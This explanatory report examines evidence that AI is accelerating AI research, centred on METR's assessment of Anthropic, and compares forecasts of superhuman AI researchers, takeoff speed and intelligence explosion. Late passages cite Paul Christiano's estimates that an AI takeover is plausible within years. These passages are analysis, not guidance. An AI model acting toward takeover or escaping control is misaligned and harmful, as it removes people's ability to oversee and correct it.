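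This weakness would matter a great deal if Naam is right to expect that a self-sustaining loop needs conceptual advances. Anthropic argues that such advances come years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could greatly speed up AI development while failing at original research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

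### From faster tasks to faster projects

Weak links limit research projects as well as economies, because AI research includes much more than coding. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also lists choosing ideas, designing experiments and monitoring training runs. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project takes 64% of the original time and is about 1.6 times as fast.

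More generally, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s + s/k).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

By this arithmetic, AI would have to speed up at least 87.5% of the work to produce the eightfold initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden assumed. Anthropic reports one effect of this kind, which is that human review has become a bottleneck as AI writes more of the company's code.

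Data on software developers show a similar gap. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools were associated with larger increases in the number of code changes than in finished projects and releases. They also found more new applications but no corresponding rise in total use.

The table assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may take on projects that need more code once coding takes less time. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code. All his economic models implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

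Estimating how long the same output would have taken without AI overstates the gain because, as Epoch AI points out, engineers without AI would have built less or something else.

A company's progress may also speed up less than its coding does, because its experiments compete for the same chips. Ho and Whitfill have proposed experiments on compute that could help measure this effect.

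## What has been observed inside AI companies

Uplift is hard to measure in trials, partly because the people who rely most on AI won't work without it. An evaluator can instead check inside a company whether its models are improving faster than they used to. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. Data from OpenAI and Google look much less impressive because they measure how often AI agents complete everyday research tasks without help.

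### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. Lorica points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

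It did see those models' benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the earliest in July and the latest in September or October.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI combines public benchmarks with Anthropic's internal ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This acceleration factor compares rates of progress, so it doesn't mean that the models are 1.9 times as capable or that the staff are 1.9 times as productive.

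Overall, METR thinks that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that the result surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The team is therefore less likely to have read its own expectations into ambiguous data.

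### How much the estimate depends on method

A confidence interval accounts for noise in the data but not for errors in the method. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave acceleration factors from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

The estimated speedup depends on where the earlier period is divided from the later one. Anthropic tried two dividing points when it published scores for Claude Mythos Preview in April. With the division at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the division at Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The 67.4 figure covers only a few months, so one unusually strong model could account for most of the increase.

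METR's later data cover a full year, so they are less sensitive to any one model. They also help test whether Mythos Preview was a single jump. If it was, each further month of ordinary progress would pull the average back towards the old rate. But METR's October factor of 1.9 matches the lower of Anthropic's April estimates, so the faster pace seems to have lasted. The match gives no sign that the pace kept rising. If each new model sped up research more than the last, the factor should climb as newer models are added, although these estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate rise.

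When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case rivals' inflated scores could hide some of the real acceleration in the combined data, making 1.4 too low.

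Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. Catching up could explain some of the difference between 1.9 and 1.4, but probably not the whole acceleration. If the leading companies had all improved at the same steady rate, and Anthropic had caught up over the past year by improving 1.9 times as fast, it would have started about 11 months behind. A gap that large seems unlikely, at least in programming, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time horizon than GPT-5 in November 2025.

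The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic's recent pace would be about 29 points a year (1.9 times 15.5). If a more typical earlier pace were 20 points a year, the acceleration factor would be only about 1.5. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges this possibility, and also that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. But METR thinks the figure could underestimate future acceleration if Anthropic automates more kinds of research.

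### Whether compute explains it

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, May 2026) discusses a one-off jump in training compute as a rival explanation for the Mythos Preview result. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Companies have increased training compute rapidly for years, but steady growth in compute can explain only steady progress, not an acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's training compute had been tripling every year and had accounted for half of its earlier progress, the share that Davidson and Houlden assumed for the industry. For compute alone to make progress 1.9 times as fast, it would have had to grow about 22-fold in a year. Outsiders can't check for an increase on that scale, but METR could because it had Anthropic's internal compute figures.

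This finding doesn't cover all of a company's spending. Anthropic also pays for staff and for the chips that run its experiments and its own AI agents. According to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Imas and Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

Their finding and METR's could both be right. When Anthropic buys more computing power to run coding agents, an economist can count the purchase as an increase in inputs, and METR can attribute the resulting progress to AI. The loop depends on whether the gains pay for the extra computing power or investors have to keep funding it.

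### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

On METR's central figures, the pace of progress rose by 90%. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by 72%, making progress about 1.7 times as fast. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, progress would have to have been about 2.25 times as fast overall, which is above METR's central estimate but well within its range.

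Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI contributes to their research mainly by assisting them, not through fully autonomous work, although The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy on scaling, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So the acceleration, if real, has happened before the full automation that most growth models assume.

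Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, and three times the figure in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration of the loop.

METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee does not make the whole company proportionally faster. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In METR's May survey of technical workers, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

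Even a true 12-fold gain might only double the pace of progress. If the gain were equivalent to having 12 times as many researchers, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast under Davidson and Houlden's median assumption about duplicated work and shared chips. Their full range of assumptions gives 1.5 to 4.4 times, which is too wide to confirm METR's estimate. But the calculation shows how staff can honestly report very large gains while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

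### The search for bottlenecks

METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months.

METR has little confidence in this conclusion. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. METR had 11 weeks of access, and more time might have changed its view again. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so readers can't tell which ones METR examined most closely or what changed its mind.

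The finding is also weak evidence about Ho and Whitfill's compute objection, which concerns research on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic keeps buying chips, so its researchers could find no shortage of ideas or computing power over the next year even if the loop would fade without new chips. METR's conclusion is therefore more relevant to forecasts for 2027 than to whether software alone could sustain a takeoff.

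For an investor, this distinction affects which companies gain. If progress depends on continued chip purchases, some of its value will go to chip makers and power companies. AI companies will need less from these suppliers if software improvements can sustain progress on their own.

### Why Anthropic's own figures differ

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI speeds up its work. They look inconsistent partly because they cover different models and measure different things.

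| Measure | Models or date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI estimate, divided at Claude Opus 4.5 | Up to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times the earlier pace |
| METR's AECI estimate | With the newest unreleased models, October 2026 | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
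| METR's AECI estimate, all developers | October 2026 | 1.4 times the earlier pace |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | 26% |

A system card is the technical and safety document that a company publishes with a new model. Infobae explains that METR's estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the Opus 5.5 card gives an estimate of at least 1.5. Because that is a minimum, it is compatible with METR's figure, but it is not a claim that AI has doubled the pace.

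The last row comes from a September post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

Such a large rise doesn't mean that research sped up by a similar factor. The index counts work only once Claude leads it, so a modest improvement in the model could add a lot of work that Claude was already mostly doing. The share also limits how much the work Claude leads can speed up the company. If that work took 26% of staff time before and now took none, the company's work as a whole would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would need AI to help with the other 74%.

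The dates and definitions matter most for Anthropic's safety commitments. Anthropic's August risk report assessed the danger from AI that automates research, based on the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

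METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that Anthropic's survey of model use provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, which is roughly what METR reported finding in November. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

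Observers also disagree about whether Anthropic has passed a later threshold, for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the November assessment with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. According to Naam, Anthropic says it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress.

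People could disagree about whether Anthropic has doubled its pace if some use the total acceleration of 1.9 and others use AI's contribution of about 1.7. They could also disagree if they compare against different earlier periods. Before treating a claim that Anthropic has or hasn't "doubled its pace" as new information, an analyst should check whether the figure includes unreleased models, which years it uses as the baseline, and whether it counts all causes or only AI.

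### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed on the research tasks that staff give them. Naam used these figures in November to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do.

Naam puts the time horizon at an 80% success rate at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that the time horizons implied by current models' ECI scores on METR's scale are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, is more than 100 times too high.

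Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task. Naam cites an estimate that experts could be up to ten times faster, and notes that *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark times and real ones could differ a lot. Dividing his ratios by ten leaves gaps of roughly 3.3 and 4.1 times. If horizons double every four months, those gaps would close in seven or eight months, or the original ones in about 20.

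Using an 80% success rate also makes real work look harder. Staff sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes fail. If one task in ten is impossible for these reasons, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam got his 16-minute figure by raising OpenAI's published horizon to allow for this, and he says the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much.

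His more important claim is that the gap is widening. At the 80% level, he finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. A constant gap would delay a takeoff by a fixed time, but if real-world horizons grow more slowly than benchmark ones, the delay gets longer every month, and forecasts based on METR's chart will be less accurate for dates further in the future.

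But a few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and the success rates depend on which tasks staff choose to give the agents. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them harder tasks, including harder ones of the same length, so success rates could rise slowly even if the agents had become much more capable. Staff may also keep back tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the agents look better than they are.

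OpenAI's results on longer tasks also look more favourable than its 80% horizon suggests. Its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, and even that rate can save a researcher a lot of time if failures are quick to spot.

Naam's figures and METR's assessment are compatible mainly because people still direct the work at Anthropic. An 80% horizon measures how long a task an agent can complete alone with an 80% success rate. Agents working under human direction can speed up the work well before anyone would trust them with a whole project. Short horizons on real tasks are therefore much better evidence against imminent full automation than against an acceleration that has already begun.

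There is still disagreement about the next year or two. If agents remain unreliable on long tasks, people will have to check more and more work, and Anthropic's acceleration could level off. If reliability on real tasks catches up with benchmark scores, much of that checking will become unnecessary. Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to tell which is happening. OpenAI's longer series is more useful, although the company changed its method in November.

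### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

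Readers can see METR's estimate of the acceleration, the range around it and METR's stated doubts, but they can't reconstruct how METR weighed the most important evidence. The bottleneck finding is the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Readers also have to trust METR's claims that training compute didn't grow unusually fast and that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration.

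Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that disclosing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace soon. He wants AI companies to compete to publish such data, and thinks OpenAI and Google have begun to do so.

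McCandlish's reason implies that Anthropic believes it knows what is driving the speed-up and that its rivals may not. That would matter to investors because a secret method could protect a lead for a while. But a company would also want to hide ordinary commercial information, so the redactions themselves are weak evidence that such a method exists.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the argument, because much of it has several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. With the full data, outsiders could at least test whether a different starting date or a different treatment of compute changes the result.

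Anthropic has mixed incentives when it reports rapid progress. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company planned to sell shares to the public later in November, and evidence of rapid progress could make those shares more attractive. The same evidence also strengthens the case for regulation and for the industry slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive has called for. METR is a useful check on exaggeration because it is funded by donations and has criticised Anthropic's analysis before. But it depended on Anthropic for the AECI scores, the compute figures and access to the people it interviewed.

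METR's work is still the best public evidence that AI is speeding up research at a leading company. It deserves more weight than staff polls or the share of code that Claude writes, because it measures the models' progress and an outside group reached the conclusion. The evidence that AI caused most of the change is weaker, since METR calls that part a guess. The evidence for any claim about the whole industry is weaker still, given the factor of 1.4 across all developers.

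McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The most useful additions would be AECI scores for every model in the series and yearly growth in compute for training, experiments and internal agents. Analysts could then recalculate the acceleration and test how much of it the extra compute explains.

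## What forecasters and experts expect

METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within a week, several well-known forecasters had brought their predicted dates forward, one of them by about three years. The large expert surveys predate the report, and most of them put human-level AI decades away.

The AI Futures Project was among the first to respond. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. SAR is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Paul Christiano and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also gave forecasts in November.

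The other forecasts come from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other topics. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest dates. The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Korzekwa and colleagues reported the 2023 survey, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a result from the December 2024 survey.

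| Who | Milestone | Date or probability | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | November 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | "Reasonable chance" within a year | November 2026 |
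| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system", a harder test | Median October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
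| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey (Todd) | AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median about 2054 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey (Korzekwa) | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey (Korzekwa) | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 |

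### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading AI company's progress in three stages. The first stage estimates when the company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. The project calls AI this capable an automated coder.

The next stage, from the automated coder to SAR, depends mainly on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the project calls research taste, because a shortage of chips limits the benefit of faster coding. The last stage begins when AI does all the research and ends with superintelligence. It takes months in some simulations, but in others the acceleration fades and the company has to wait for more chips.

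The forecasters run the model many times with different inputs, then adjust the results by judgement. Only some of the inputs are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. At first they predicted when the automated coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon such a coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had assumed an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

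In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. They prefer uplift. A simple version of that method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

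Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain, which is the speedup minus 1, then has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one of these inputs affects the estimate.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder arrives |
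|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey in April | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months, the rate that Anthropic's surveys imply | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
| 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's second trial | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

Uncertainty about today's uplift alone therefore moves the date by more than two and a half years, and nobody has measured that uplift reliably. The date depends much less on the uplift needed, even though that number seems the most speculative.

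The full model also lets the doubling time shorten as AI automates more work. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027. The three methods gave him similar dates, which he found mildly reassuring, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Why the project moved to 2027

METR's central figures imply that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

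Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, then looking at when SAR arrived in those. They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match METR's estimate for November | Median February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
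| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

The February 2027 forecast deserves the least weight, because a model that gave the observed acceleration less than a 4% chance may be wrong. The few simulations that match the acceleration could match for the wrong reasons, which would make their predictions for 2027 unreliable too. The forecasters looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusions. They also found that the date moves later if they keep only simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, because the speed-up then grows more slowly.

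The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen to only 1.3 times its earlier level. If AI caused 80% of that rise, it would have made progress only 1.24 times as fast, barely more than the figure for May. Not all the simpler methods need the 1.7 figure, but they mostly rely on data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the topic urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

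The project has moved its dates both earlier and later since it published *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
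| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The move to later dates at the end of 2025 came mostly from improvements to the model. With Lifland's inputs, its median date for a superhuman coder became about five years later. About two of those years came from lowering the estimated effect of AI on research before full automation, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Assuming slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and including experiment compute added about another. New evidence did more to bring the dates forward in 2026, especially METR's faster trend in the spring and its report in November.

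The ranges around the medians are also very wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### Christiano and a milder reading

In 2018 Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before it became extremely powerful. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano now thinks there is "a reasonable chance that in a year" companies will have built AI much better than humans at almost everything. Patel says Christiano sees a one in three chance, on the current path, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

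If Christiano is right and world output then doubles within a year, without first doubling over four years, the takeoff would be fast by his own 2018 test. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano's account, apart from the dates, is very close to what he would have said in 2016.

Christiano's main argument is a comparison with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and that the same could happen in machine learning. He accepts that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but says AI companies are trying much harder to automate it.

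He also told his audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover was high within three years and "material" within six to 18 months. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast as they can. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on OpenAI's safety committee, but he speaks for himself.

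Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He gives SAR in 2027 slightly less than an even chance. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the November change came from people who had not taken the AI companies' earlier statements seriously enough. In *AI #194*, he advises readers to prepare both for a chaotic 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

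### Forecasts of takeoff speed

Few studies have asked forecasters how fast AI would improve after it automates research. In the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that automated research would cause rapid acceleration, and how that acceleration would affect society. They gave these estimates for several hypothetical AI test results.

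Unlike asking for a date, this design can show what people disagree about. If someone's estimate hardly changes between a weak test result and a strong one, the disagreement is about what happens after automation, and better benchmarks won't resolve it. But 18 people are too few to represent a field, and they answered more than a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project forecasts takeoff speed directly. In December 2025 its model, with Lifland's inputs, gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it would do so in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure more because the model leaves out automation of chipmaking and the wider economy, which would take longer to affect takeoff speed than better software would.

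Research taste accounts for most of the difference between simulations. In the median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the last, so the intelligence explosion would need more chips to continue. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster. In August, the forecasters began including the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

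In the model, early takeoffs also tend to be fast, because the inputs that make AI useful early also make it improve quickly later. The doublings shortened at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo is not sure this pattern is right. He suggests a late takeoff could be extremely fast because companies would have far more chips by then.

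The November forecasts also imply a view on takeoff speed. Suppose someone gives SAR a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and gives AI that can automate all white-collar work a 50% chance by the same date. If SAR has to come first, these numbers imply a 77% chance that the broader system arrives by the end of 2027, given that SAR does. People who accept the project's date for SAR but expect a slower takeoff should therefore put the chance of full white-collar automation by that date well below 50%.

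### How good the forecasts have been

Most forecasters have underestimated AI's recent progress on measurable tasks. Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared several predictions with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
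| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts for mathematics were even further off. The researchers in the December 2024 survey expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a problem of the kind OpenAI says it solved in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet fully validated that proof. Todd had given only a 7% chance of that happening by December 2027.

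These misses are not fully independent, because one mistaken assumption affected several questions. In early 2025 forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and many assumed that progress would slow partway back to its old rate. The benchmarks also cover tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved most. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, so their record gives no reason to think they have underestimated AI's economic effects.

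Todd found that superforecasters and the general public were the least accurate at predicting AI progress, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

*AI 2027* has done unusually well for such an aggressive scenario. In April 2026 the project judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August it raised this to 70–90%. After METR's report, it estimated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario, but this estimate covers only one quantity at one company, whereas the earlier grades combined several measures. The project made all three assessments itself. But Naam, who thinks the scenario badly overstates what AI can do in real research, writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI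 are Wrong* that these forecasters and evaluators have in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to their scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Critics often treat 2027 as the scenario's predicted date, but a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

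The same forecasters have a much weaker record on politics. *AI 2027* forecast that China would centralise its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly forecast chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but it greatly overestimated the amount of AI propaganda. This matters more now that governments and companies are debating whether to slow AI development.

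Longer-range forecasts of human-level AI have a mixed history. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said since 2001 that human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Such a large change in one year suggests that the 2022 respondents had not thought much about their answers.

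Mowshowitz thinks that if 2027 ends without SAR, forecasters who gave it a serious chance should lose some credibility but not all of it. How much they should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose one forecaster said 60%, another said 10%, and both seemed equally trustworthy beforehand. The odds would become 2.25 to 1 in favour of the second if SAR doesn't arrive (90% divided by 40%), and 6 to 1 in favour of the first if it does (60% divided by 10%).

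### Why the forecasts differ

Question wording explains a surprising amount of the gap between forecasts. In the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and colleagues asked about two milestones that sound nearly equivalent. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could replace people in every occupation. The answers also depended on whether respondents gave a probability for a given year or a year for a given probability.

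The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its panel gave an 80% chance. The experts' median date is 2050, so the implied chance of AGI by then is about 40% (half of 80%), and the unconditional median is later. The panel's AGI also has to beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas SAR only has to do AI research. Someone could therefore expect SAR in 2027 and still accept a much later date for the panel's AGI.

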